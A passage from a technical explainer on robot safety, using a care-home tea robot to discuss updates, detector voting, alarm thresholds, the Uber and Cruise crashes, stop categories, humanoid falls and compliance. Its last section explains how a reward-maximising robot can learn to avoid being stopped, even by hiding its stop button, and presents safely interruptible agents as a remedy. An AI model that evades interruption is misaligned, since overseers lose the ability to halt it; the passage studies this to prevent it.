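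The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* do not change the Machinery Regulation's start date of January 2027, so the regulation may cover learning machines for up to 18 months before the new AI requirements apply. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's article on monitoring products after sale, and such monitoring could help reveal a bad update. None of these provisions sets how many incident-free hours a new version needs.

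### Freezing the policy or correcting it

A maker can protect the safety record by freezing the policy. If the 100 robots ran one version for 41 months without a dangerous error, the maker could support the claim that such errors occur less than once in a million hours. Freezing the design sometimes has a legal advantage too. For high-risk systems that remain fully under the AI Act, the omnibus lets providers keep selling an existing model without new obligations as long as its design stays the same.

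But a frozen policy keeps its faults. Suppose the care-home robot lets go of one type of mug too early and scalds someone once every 50,000 hours. Over 3 million hours, it would cause about 60 scalds, which would give the maker strong evidence that the robot is unsafe.

Whether to update depends on the size of the known fault and the risk of adding a new one. Let k be the hourly rate of harm from the known fault, b the chance that an update introduces a new fault, and m the hourly rate of harm from that new fault. If the update fully corrects the old fault, it reduces expected harm when

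bm < k.

Suppose one update in 20 introduces a fault that scalds someone once in 10,000 hours. Then the expected harm from updating, bm, is one scald in 200,000 hours. This is a quarter of the mug fault's rate, so the maker should update. If the known fault scalded someone only once in a million hours, the same update would increase expected harm fivefold. In practice, the maker knows the known fault's rate, k, much better than b or m. That favours correcting serious faults promptly and leaving trivial ones for a later release.

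Trying the update on ten robots first limits the harm if the update is unsafe. In a month those robots run 7,300 hours, which gives a 52% chance of seeing at least one scald from the new fault. The expected number of scalds is 0.7, compared with 7.3 if the whole fleet had switched at once. There may not be time for a month-long trial if the update is an urgent security patch.

Sometimes the maker can correct a fault without retraining. People in the homes could stop using the mug, or the maker could lower the speed limit near chairs. The policy stays the same, so most of its record still applies.

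Updating every three months instead of every month would give each version 219,000 hours and narrow the gap from 41 times to 14, but each update would change more at once, and known faults would last longer. Even if the policy doesn't change, its evidence eventually goes out of date because the care home changes. Eder and colleagues note that the force of a contact and the part of the body it strikes vary greatly from person to person, and suggest that a robot may need calibrating to each person. Clean hours with last year's residents are weaker evidence that the robot is safe for a new resident who is frailer than any of them.

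## False stops, missed hazards and the choice of a safe state

The care-home robot's safety function has to decide when to stop the arm, whichever version of the policy the robot runs. A missed hazard is a real hazard that the safety function doesn't respond to, and a false stop is a stop when there is no hazard. Missed hazards can injure residents, while false stops usually just delay serving the tea. Designers can often reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, which is the simplest form of the conflict between reliability and safety.

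Stopping can also cause harm. A walking robot that loses power falls over. In 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road while pulling over to what its software had classified as a safer position.

### Voting between detectors

Suppose a detector misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless movements. The designer adds a second detector with the same error rates, and the two make their errors independently.

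If either detector can stop the robot, a hazard gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But a harmless movement goes ahead only if neither detector raises an alarm, which happens 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, so false stops rise to 1.99%. If both detectors must agree before the robot stops, it misses 1.99% of hazards and makes false stops on 0.01% of harmless movements.

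With three detectors, the designer can require any two to agree. If each errs with probability p, the chance that at least two err together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which is about 0.03% for p = 1%. This applies to misses and false stops alike. The table assumes that ten of the care-home robot's 10,000 daily movements are hazardous.

| Arrangement | Hazards missed | Harmless movements stopped | Missed hazards a year | False stops a day |
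|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% | 37 | 100 |
| Two, either can stop the robot | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.4 | 199 |
| Two, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% | 73 | 1 |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 3 |

With two detectors, the designer can reduce one kind of error, false stops or missed hazards, only by increasing the other. A third detector lets the designer reduce both at once, but it adds hardware to buy and maintain.

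### Detectors that fail together

These figures depend on independence, which is hard to achieve. If two detectors use the same camera, steam from the cup can blind both. Suppose a share β of each detector's misses has a cause that affects every detector, and the rest are independent. If each detector misses a share m of hazards, the chance that two detectors both miss one is roughly

βm + ((1 − β)m)².

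With m = 1% and β = 10%, this comes to 0.108%, about 11 times the figure for independent detectors. The two-out-of-three vote would miss about 0.12% instead of 0.03%. Adding more detectors of this kind cannot bring the miss rate below 0.1%, because steam on the lens makes them all fail together.

Separate cameras don't help much if the same neural network interprets their images. Two different networks may also share a weakness if they learned from the same recordings. If no recording shows a resident under a blanket, for example, both may fail to recognise her as a person. The FailBench results suggest how large this effect can be. A majority vote of the three best judges scored only 0.78, while three independent judges as good as the best one, each right 76% of the time on both successes and failures, would have scored about 0.85. Part of the shortfall arose because the other two judges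 were somewhat weaker, but shared errors probably explain much of it.

Detectors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. Steam that blurs a camera image does not affect a pressure-sensitive cover on the robot's arm. However, the cover detects a person only after contact, so it cannot replace the camera for hazards that require the robot to stop earlier.

### Moving the alarm threshold

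Many detectors output a score, and the robot stops when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless movements follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those of hazardous movements have mean μ and the same standard deviation. For a threshold t,

share of harmless movements stopped = 1 − Φ(t),

share of hazards missed = Φ(t − μ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

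| Mean score of hazards | Threshold | False stops in 10,000 harmless movements | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1,587 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 228 | 16% |
| 3 | 3 | 13.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 13.5 | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes nearly all the false stops but lets half the hazards through. A detector that separates hazards from harmless movements more clearly, with a hazardous mean of 5, misses 2.3% of hazards at a threshold of 3. To match that miss rate, the weaker detector would need a threshold of 1 and would cause 1,587 false stops. A better detector therefore eases the conflict, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, which only shifts the burden to different people.

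Someone still has to choose the threshold. Suppose one missed hazard is as bad as K false stops, and hazards make up a share π of all movements. The total cost is lowest at

t = μ/2 + (1/μ) ln((1 − π)/(Kπ)).

With the weaker detector (μ = 3) and one hazardous movement in 1,000, the best threshold for K = 100 is about 2.3, which gives nearly 120 false stops a day and misses 23% of hazards. For K = 10,000, the best threshold is about 0.7, which misses only 1.2% of hazards but gives about 2,300 false stops a day, or one every 38 seconds. A developer who raises the threshold until the robot runs smoothly has also chosen a value of K, probably without calculating it.

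Real scores seldom follow such tidy distributions. The model is least trustworthy in unfamiliar situations. A learned detector may give a hazard unlike anything in its training data such a low score that lowering the threshold slightly would not catch it.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had designed the driving software to delay emergency braking "because of concerns about false alarms".

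The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

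The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. The car covered about 60 feet during the one-second delay and hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, steered 0.02 seconds before impact.

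The delay made the crash worse, but removing it alone would not have helped much. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the software limited how quickly deceleration could build up in order to keep the ride smooth. With the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times higher, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The larger failure was missing the hazard in the four seconds before, when gentler braking would have been enough.

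Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The two systems were independent, but they could not be relied on to work side by side. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but British researchers who re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that the system avoided the impact or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

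The Volvo system handles doubt less disruptively by warning before it brakes. In the simulations, it warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. A robot could likewise use a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping. With the weaker detector in the table, thresholds of 1 for slowing and 3 for stopping would make the robot slow or stop for 97.7% of hazards, and stop fully for only 13.5 harmless movements a day. But it would slow without stopping for half the hazards, so this works only if a slow arm is much less dangerous.

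Uber later removed the delay, changed its radar frequencies, left the Volvo system on and improved how the software tracked people. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The company reported no rise in hard braking caused by false alarms. This fits the threshold calculation, in which better detection reduces misses without adding false stops. The evidence is limited because the report came from Uber and covered testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

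Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although that count does not show how many involved unnecessary braking. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, investigated unexpected hard braking by driverless cars from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It closed the inquiry after a recall and data from Cruise showing fewer such incidents. Cruise's updates included improvements to perception, prediction and planning.

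### When people switch the protection off

In the threshold example, a setting of 2 gives 228 false stops a day and about eight justified ones, so the staff would find no danger behind 96% of the stops. After a few weeks they may assume that every stop is false, or look for a way to prevent the stops.

Factory workers do the same with guards that get in their way. In a 2006 report, HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated from a survey that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time, largely to work faster or more conveniently. The survey covered obstructive guards of every kind, so it does not show how much false stops contributed, but frequent stops are clearly inconvenient. Engineers can also bypass protection for reasons that seem sound at the time, as they did when Uber switched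 off the Volvo system.

Bypassing can reverse the benefit of a sensitive setting. Suppose the safety function misses a share m of hazards when it is on, and the staff switch it off for a share b of the time. The share of hazards that get through is

b + (1 − b)m.

At a threshold of 2, m is 16%. If the false stops led the staff to switch the function off more than about 41% of the time, more than half of all hazards would be missed. A threshold of 3 would then protect residents better if the staff left the function on, but a designer who ignored how people respond to false stops would still choose 2.

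Shortening each false stop may work better than accepting more missed hazards. If a carer has to walk over and press a reset button, and each stop lasts a minute, 228 false stops a day take 3.8 hours. If the robot continues by itself after three seconds without a hazard, they take about 11 minutes. Staff then have much less reason to interfere, and an attacker who deliberately triggers stops causes less disruption. But a robot that restarts automatically may start moving while someone is still in its way.

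### Three ways to stop a machine

Designers also have to decide how the robot should stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What the machine does | Effect on an arm carrying tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately | Brakes grip the joints and the tea may slop out |
| 1 | Brakes under control with the motors powered, then cuts the power | The cup can stay level, but the arm travels further |
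| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps the motors powered | The arm holds its position and can resume quickly |

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts. Many robot arms have brakes that springs close and electricity holds open, so a power cut applies them. Lifts and lorries use the same principle. But nothing controls the arm's path during the stop, and an arm without brakes drops.

A category 1 stop needs working motors and control electronics until the machine stands still. If those parts have failed, the machine may not stop as planned, so designers usually add a timer that cuts the power even if the machine is still moving. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered after the arm has stopped, and a safety function has to check that the arm stays still. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so every emergency stop ends with the power off.

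Hot tea makes the choice between these categories matter. When a cup decelerates at a rate a, the surface of the tea tilts, and the liquid at the edge of a cup of radius r rises by

ra/g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a cup with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the rim, the tea reaches the rim at about 2.5 metres per second squared. An arm moving at 1 metre per second then needs at least 20 cm to stop without spilling. In practice the liquid sloshes and may rise about twice as high, so the distance is closer to 40 cm. A category 0 stop could halt the arm within a few centimetres, which would protect a resident from a blow but could throw near-boiling tea over her. A lid or a lower speed limit near people would remove much of this conflict, because the arm could then stop quickly without a spill.

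### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power is a safe way to stop a robot only if the robot stays where it is without power. A robot on a wide wheeled base does. A humanoid has a high centre of mass above two small feet and relies on its motors to constantly correct its balance, so it falls when its joints no longer resist gravity.

A stiff pole pivoting at the ankle gives a rough idea of the time available. If its centre of mass is at height L and it starts with a small lean θ₀, the lean after time t is

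θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(L/g).

For a height of 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds, and a lean of 1 degree grows to 20 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. The robot can fall faster if its knees also give way. A frail resident beside it would have almost no time to move. An 80 kg robot of these proportions releases about 700 joules as it falls, about as much as a 7 kg ball dropped from 10 metres.

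Michele Silva, who works for a functional-safety firm, warned that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Robot makers take this danger seriously, though they told the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 article carried by Mint, that they did not know of anyone seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. The German company Neura Robotics says its two-legged 4NE1, which weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a failed knee joint. If it can't, it collapses onto itself. This releases roughly the same energy as a fall, but the robot doesn't reach people standing a metre or two away.

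Agility Robotics, an American company, also uses distance. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's Digit 5 monitors for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. Once seated, it has much less height to fall from. The company's promotional video shows that the movement works, but not how often the robot would fail to notice someone.

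Kneeling takes time, so the detector has to trigger early. If a robot 1.7 metres tall needs two seconds to kneel and a person approaches at 1.5 metres per second, the robot must start kneeling when the person is 4.7 metres away to finish before they are close enough for it to fall on them. This may be practical in a warehouse aisle, but in a care-home corridor somebody is nearly always within 4.7 metres, so the robot would spend much of the day kneeling. A humanoid that kneels only for serious faults would get more work done, but would rely on its balance whenever it stood beside a resident.

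Some makers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. For a care home with level floors and lifts, this is probably the better choice. Legs would help on stairs, but they would make the robot depend on power to stay safe.

Standards do not yet settle these questions. The original proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by BSI, the British standards body, explained that the rules for industrial robots did not address the risks of mobility and that those for driverless trucks excluded self-balancing machines. The resulting draft, described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee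 draft under consultation. The committee expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, according to the Mint article. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a project, begun in March 2026, to adopt it in Europe.

Even the finished standard would not cover a humanoid in a care home, because the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that research on controlling falls and hardware failures is growing, but that adaptation of the main safety standards lags behind.

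### The Cruise accident

A safe state can also be wrong because the machine has misunderstood its situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

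The Cruise car moved after the collision as a safety measure. Cruise's software pulled the car out of traffic after some collisions and kept it still after others. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise submitted, the subsystem that classified collisions mistook the impact for a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option.

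Pulling over makes it less likely that another vehicle will hit the stopped car, and it keeps the traffic lane clear. Cruise's cars had already drawn complaints for obstructing traffic and emergency crews. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the collision had made that harder to detect. The car's own body blocked its laser sensors' view of the pedestrian around the time of impact. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Investigators found no hardware or software fault, and the parts worked as specified, as they had on the Mars Polar Lander.

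The accident also began with a missed hazard. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact.

When a person may be in danger, a machine should usually stop first and check afterwards. Uber's software instead waited before it braked, and Cruise's hardly waited before it moved the car again. After a collision, staying still a little longer risks much less harm than moving with someone underneath. Koopman argues that the Cruise car should at least have needed approval from its remote-assistance staff before moving. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and could see and hear signs that it had hit someone. The car would have had to stand still for only about three more seconds before they could begin to assess the situation.

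Cruise recalled the software on 950 units and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in the same circumstances. Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged* gives the company's estimate that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, there would be one such crash every three and a half months to three years. The estimate's tenfold range shows how little Cruise could know about such an unusual event.

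### Choosing a safe state for the care-home robot

No single safe state suits every moment of a tea delivery.

| When the fault occurs | Risk of stopping on the spot | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is carrying a cup along an empty corridor | Spilled tea on the floor | Slow down gradually, then stop |
| The arm is above a resident's lap | She knocks the cup as she moves | Withdraw the cup slowly, then stop |
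| The resident and the gripper both hold the cup | She pulls against a locked gripper | Hold the cup steady and call a carer |
| The robot is in a doorway during a fire alarm | It blocks the exit | Roll clear, then stop |

The alternatives are gentler but depend on more parts. A simple stop needs a sensor, a switch and a brake, whose failure rates an engineer can add up. Withdrawing the cup also needs the motors, the joint sensors and a correct estimate of where the resident is. Let c₀ be the chance that a simple stop leads to a scald, c₁ the chance when the withdrawal works, C the chance when it goes wrong, and q the probability that it goes wrong. Withdrawing the cup is safer if

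(1 − q)c₁ + qC < c₀.

Suppose stopping above the lap causes a scald 1% of the time, a successful withdrawal 0.1% of the time, and a failed withdrawal 50% of the time. Withdrawing is then better only if it fails less than 1.8% of the time.

The relevant failure rate is the rate after something has already gone wrong. A robot may withdraw its arm correctly 99.9% of the time in ordinary tests, but far less often just after a collision has knocked its camera out of position or left a sleeve caught in the gripper. Testing the withdrawal on a robot without these faults would give too favourable a value of q, so testers need to create the faults first.

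Designers can limit the harm by setting a simple condition for aborting the manoeuvre. Cruise's car had one, although it served another purpose. When the trapped woman's legs made a wheel slip, the software detected that the car was not moving properly and stopped it. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The care-home robot could similarly compare the force in its joints with the expected force, and stop withdrawing its arm if the arm meets resistance. It would then have to deal with the cause of the resistance, because an arm that locks in place with a resident's fingers caught in it keeps hurting her.

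## Withstanding disturbances and yielding to people

Suppose a resident grabs the care-home robot's arm while it is holding her tea. A robust robot keeps the arm in place and finishes the delivery. A compliant robot, meaning one whose body gives way readily when pushed, lets the arm move with her hand. An arm that yields is less likely to bruise her, but it may let her fall if she grabbed it to steady herself. A similar problem arises when a carer tells the robot to stop, because that also disturbs its work.

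### Training against pushes

Humanoids mostly learn to walk in simulation, where falls do no damage. No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so developers vary the simulated physics from one attempt to the next, changing the friction of the floor, the weight of the limbs or the delay in the sensors. A policy that scores well in all these versions is more likely to work on a real floor. Developers also push the simulated robot at random moments so that it learns to recover. The care-home robot could learn this way to keep a tray level when a walking frame bumps into it.

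How the robot recovers depends on the reward. A common reward pays for staying close to a reference motion:

r = e^(−d²/s²),

where d is the distance between a part of the body and its place in the reference motion, and s sets how quickly the reward falls. If s is 10 cm, a hand 5 cm out of place earns 0.78 and a hand 15 cm out of place earns 0.11. The robot therefore earns more by resisting a push than by moving with it. The formula makes no distinction between a bump from a trolley and the hand of a person, and the simulated push has nobody behind it who could get hurt. As Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMimic*, point out, this combination of reward and random pushes encourages a policy to be as stiff as possible.

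Experiments mostly support this. In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested policies for the Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid, in simulation. Steady pulls of 5 or 10 newtons (N) moved the pulled part of the body by an average of 10.0 cm when the policy had no training under such forces, and by 6.8 cm when it had trained under simulated pulls with an unchanged reward. Both policies completed about 97% of the trials.

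In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a force gauge to push the wrist of a real G1 out of position. The force peaked at 24.59 N with an ordinary policy and at 51.14 N with one that had trained under random forces of up to 30 N on its hands. But when they simulated a person breaking free from the robot's hug, the hand's force settled above 20 N with the ordinary policy and above only 13 N with the other. Training under random forces can therefore make a robot stiffer in some motions, but not in all.

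### What stiffness costs and what it buys

A robot's hand that motors hold in position behaves roughly like a spring. If its stiffness is k and something moves it a distance x, it presses back with a force

F = kx.

A robot hand with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre (N/m) presses back with 100 N when pushed 5 cm out of place, while one with a stiffness of 200 N/m presses back with 10 N. But a load of 10 N, about the weight of a small pot of tea, makes the stiffer hand sag by 0.5 cm and the softer one by 5 cm. The table also includes the stiffness that Margolis and colleagues measured for a conventional policy in simulation and the softest setting of their own policy.

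| Stiffness | Force when pushed 5 cm | Sag under a 10 N load |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 N/m | 100 N | 0.5 cm |
| 550 N/m (conventional policy) | 27.5 N | 1.8 cm |
| 200 N/m | 10 N | 5 cm |
| 40 N/m (softest setting) | 2 N | 25 cm |

If the weight of the load is known, the controller can add an equal upward force, which removes the sag without making the hand stiffer. This works until the load changes. If a resident lifts the pot off the tray, a hand with a stiffness of 200 N/m rises by 5 cm unless the controller detects the change in time.

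Weak motor settings don't guarantee a soft robot either. Margolis and colleagues call the belief that they do a natural misconception, because a policy can compensate by commanding a position well beyond the one it needs. In their experience, the reward and the training data have the most effect on how soft the robot is.

Sensing also limits the range of stiffness a robot can achieve. Their robot inferred the outside force from the movement of its joints, with an average error of 4 N. They wanted the hand to be within 10 cm of its proper place, and a 4 N error moves the hand 10 cm at a stiffness of 40 N/m, so that was their minimum. The robot's estimate of its hand's position was off by about 1 cm, which produces a force error of 10 N at 1,000 N/m. They would accept no larger error, so that was their maximum stiffness.

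### How hard a robot may press

ISO/TS 15066, now part of the 2025 robot standard, specifies how much force is acceptable for industrial robots. ISO published it in 2016 because the 2011 standard did not cover robots that work beside people, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026). The force limits also serve as a benchmark for robots elsewhere, such as the one in the care home.

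*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits to earlier guidance from German accident insurers and to a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when they began to feel pain. The resulting limits for sustained force include 65 N for the face, 110 N for the abdomen and 140 N for the chest. The stiff hand's 100 N would therefore be acceptable against a resident's chest but not against her face. For most of the body, the specification allows twice as much force in a contact shorter than half a second.

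Pressure has its own limits, which Lu and colleagues give as 120 N per square centimetre for the chest and 160 for the back and shoulders. A hard corner with an area of 0.25 square centimetres reaches the chest limit at 30 N, so a smooth arm can become unacceptable once it holds a tool or a tray. The 2025 standard therefore lets a manufacturer validate only a particular application as collaborative, no longer the robot alone.

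An engineer can convert a force limit into a speed limit. The calculation treats the robot and the part of the body it hits as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness K between them to represent the tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, and it stays below a limit F if the robot's speed at impact is at most

v = F/√(Kμ), where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).

Suppose the robot's arm has an effective mass of 6 kg and strikes a forearm. The specification gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, so μ is 1.5 kg. With a tissue stiffness of 40,000 N/m and a limit of 320 N for a brief contact, the arm may move at up to 1.3 metres per second.

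The speed limit is much lower, 0.33 metres per second, if the resident's forearm is resting on the arm of her chair and can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues calculate this by making m_H infinite, so that μ equals the robot's 6 kg, and using the sustained-force limit, here 160 N. They note that for trapped body parts the specification itself lowers only the force limit and doesn't change the masses. They also criticise its rule that m_R is half the robot arm's moving mass plus the load. The rule is often too cautious, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and so permits too high a speed.

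A compliant policy does little to soften the initial impact. In the example with the free forearm, the force peaks about 10 milliseconds after contact, while the humanoid policies of Li and Lu issue a new command only every 20 milliseconds. A lower speed, a lighter arm or padding would reduce that peak. Compliance matters after the peak, when a stiff arm would keep pressing.

The limits also have gaps that matter in a care home. They are based on healthy adults, and a frail resident may bruise at a force that a healthy adult would barely notice. They don't cover the indirect effects of a push, either. A force well below the pain limit for the chest could still knock over a resident who is unsteady on her feet, or tip tea into a seated resident's lap.

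### Robots that learn to yield

To make a robot yield, developers have to change the reward so that it no longer treats yielding as an error. Margolis and colleagues do this by moving the target. If a force F acts on the hand, its target shifts from x_ref, its place in the reference motion, to

x = x_ref + F/k,

where k is the stiffness that the operator has chosen. At 200 N/m, a 10 N pull moves the target by 5 cm. Before training, software works out a posture for the whole body that puts the hand there while keeping the feet in place and the robot balanced. During training, the policy receives the original motion and its own joint readings but earns its reward for matching the shifted posture, so it has to infer the force.

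The developers tested the policy in three simulated accidents, in which the robot raised its arm into a wall, clipped a table while walking, and hit a misplaced box. At a low stiffness setting, it applied nearly half the force of a conventional policy. Both policies had trained under the same random forces, so the difference came from how the developers rewarded the responses to those forces.

Lu and colleagues instead cap the force that draws each part of the upper body back to its target. The operator can set the cap between 5 and 15 N. With a cap of 10 N, a person could move the real robot's wrist with about 10 N in different arm postures, though the force occasionally exceeded the cap by 1 to 3 N. With a cap of 5 N, the robot could also hold a balloon. The two conventional policies squeezed the balloon until the robot lost its balance and dropped it, so in this case yielding helped with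 the task.

The method in *CompliantBot* needs no new targets. A simulated spring pulls on the robot, and the reward rises as the force in the spring falls. When the desired force is set to zero, the task rewards are removed until the pull ends, then restored in full. A robot trained this way moved 18.8 cm under the steady pulls, nearly three times as far as one trained under pulls with an unchanged reward, and it completed 99.8% of trials. But moving further did not always reduce the force by much. In one test with a soft spring, the robot yielded by 10.3 cm where an ordinary policy yielded by 2.5 cm, but the average force fell only from 7.0 to 6.6 N. The reduction was larger while the robot was walking, from 13.5 to 10.3 N.

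In these experiments, yielding did not make the robots less stable. *CompliantWBC* (Do, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used a 70 kg humanoid, which can do more damage than a G1 if it falls. Its compliant policy succeeded in 98% of simulated trials with outside forces, compared with 59% for a stiff one. Resisting can also cause a fall. In one of Li's simulations, a robot running an ordinary policy kept dancing against a spring attached to its wrist until the growing force pulled it over. With a compliant policy, the robot gave way and stayed upright.

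The compliant policies were less accurate than the stiff ones. When nothing was touching the 70 kg robot, the compliant policy's error in following its commanded motion was about twice that of the stiff policy. Margolis and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in lifting a box, where the average position error rose from 1.4 to 2.7 cm, but almost none in walking. An extra centimetre of error matters more when the care-home robot is lowering a full cup onto a small table than when it is walking down a corridor.

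This drawback may be partly avoidable, because a robot can be stiffer in some directions than in others. Margolis and colleagues set stiffness against turning separately from stiffness against sideways movement. A care-home robot could likewise let a resident push the cup aside while firmly resisting tilt. None of these four projects tested a robot with an open cup of liquid.

The robots also have trouble judging the direction and strength of a push. Do and colleagues trained a network to estimate outside forces from the robot's joints. For forces between 1 and 5 N, the estimate was typically off by 33 degrees and more than twice the true strength. Above 100 N, it was off by 19 degrees and about 20% too low. A second network corrected most of the resulting error in the robot's movement. But the force estimates were least accurate for light touches, which may be all a frail resident can manage.

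Even a perfect force sensor would not reveal why someone is pushing. Li and colleagues say that their policies cannot determine which contacts to resist, because they have no information about the robot's surroundings. A resident could apply 20 N to push the cup away from her face, in which case the robot should give way, or apply the same force by leaning on the arm to stand up, in which case it should hold firm.

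### Why a robot may avoid being stopped

A stop instruction raises the same difficulty as a push if the reward counts only finished tasks. Suppose the care-home robot's reward, like that of π*0.6 (the system described earlier), subtracts one point for every step, at 50 steps a second. If carers at the nurses' station stop the robot for a minute on one delivery in ten, it loses 3,000 points per stop, or an average of 300 points each time it passes the station. A detour that takes five seconds longer subtracts only 250 points, so practice will make the robot more likely to take the detour.

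In general, if an interruption has probability q and loses the robot L points, avoiding it raises the robot's average score whenever doing so loses fewer than qL points. A robot that maximises its score can learn to do this just by trying both routes and repeating the one that scores better. It doesn't need to fear being switched off or have any concept of a carer.

A detour does little harm in itself, but the same calculation could lead a robot to park with its stop button against a wall. The emergency stops described earlier cut the power regardless of what the policy has learned, but only if someone is near enough to press the button.

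In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford proposed a remedy in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's policy with another, such as "stand still". A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if it ends up behaving as though interruptions would never happen, however often people interrupt it. Such an agent has no reason to seek or avoid interruptions.

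Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. Suppose it takes that action, receives a reward r and arrives in situation s′. (The formulas leave out the usual discount on later rewards.) One well-known rule, Q-learning, moves the estimate towards

r + max over b of Q(s′, b),

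which assumes that the agent takes the best available action next. Another, called Sarsa, moves it towards

r + Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent really took next, including one that an interruption forced on it.

Suppose the care-home robot can go through the lounge or along a back corridor. In the lounge, carrying on is worth 10 points and standing still is worth 2. The back corridor is worth 8. If carers stop the robot on half its trips through the lounge, Sarsa gives the lounge a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and the robot learns to use the corridor, where fewer people can stop it. Q-learning gives the lounge a value of 10 because it doesn't count the forced stops, so the robot keeps going through the lounge. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible.

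The proof describes what happens after unlimited practice, in which the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. It also depends on how the software records an interruption. If a carer takes the robot back to the kitchen and the software logs this as happening in the lounge, Q-learning will lower the value of the lounge as well. An agent that is indifferent to interruption would not go out of its way to break its stop button, but it would also have no reason to avoid breaking it.

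A robot that ignores interruptions also discards information, because carers rarely stop one without a reason. If they usually do it because a resident looks unwell, the robot should treat being stopped as evidence that a resident may be unwell.

### The off-switch game

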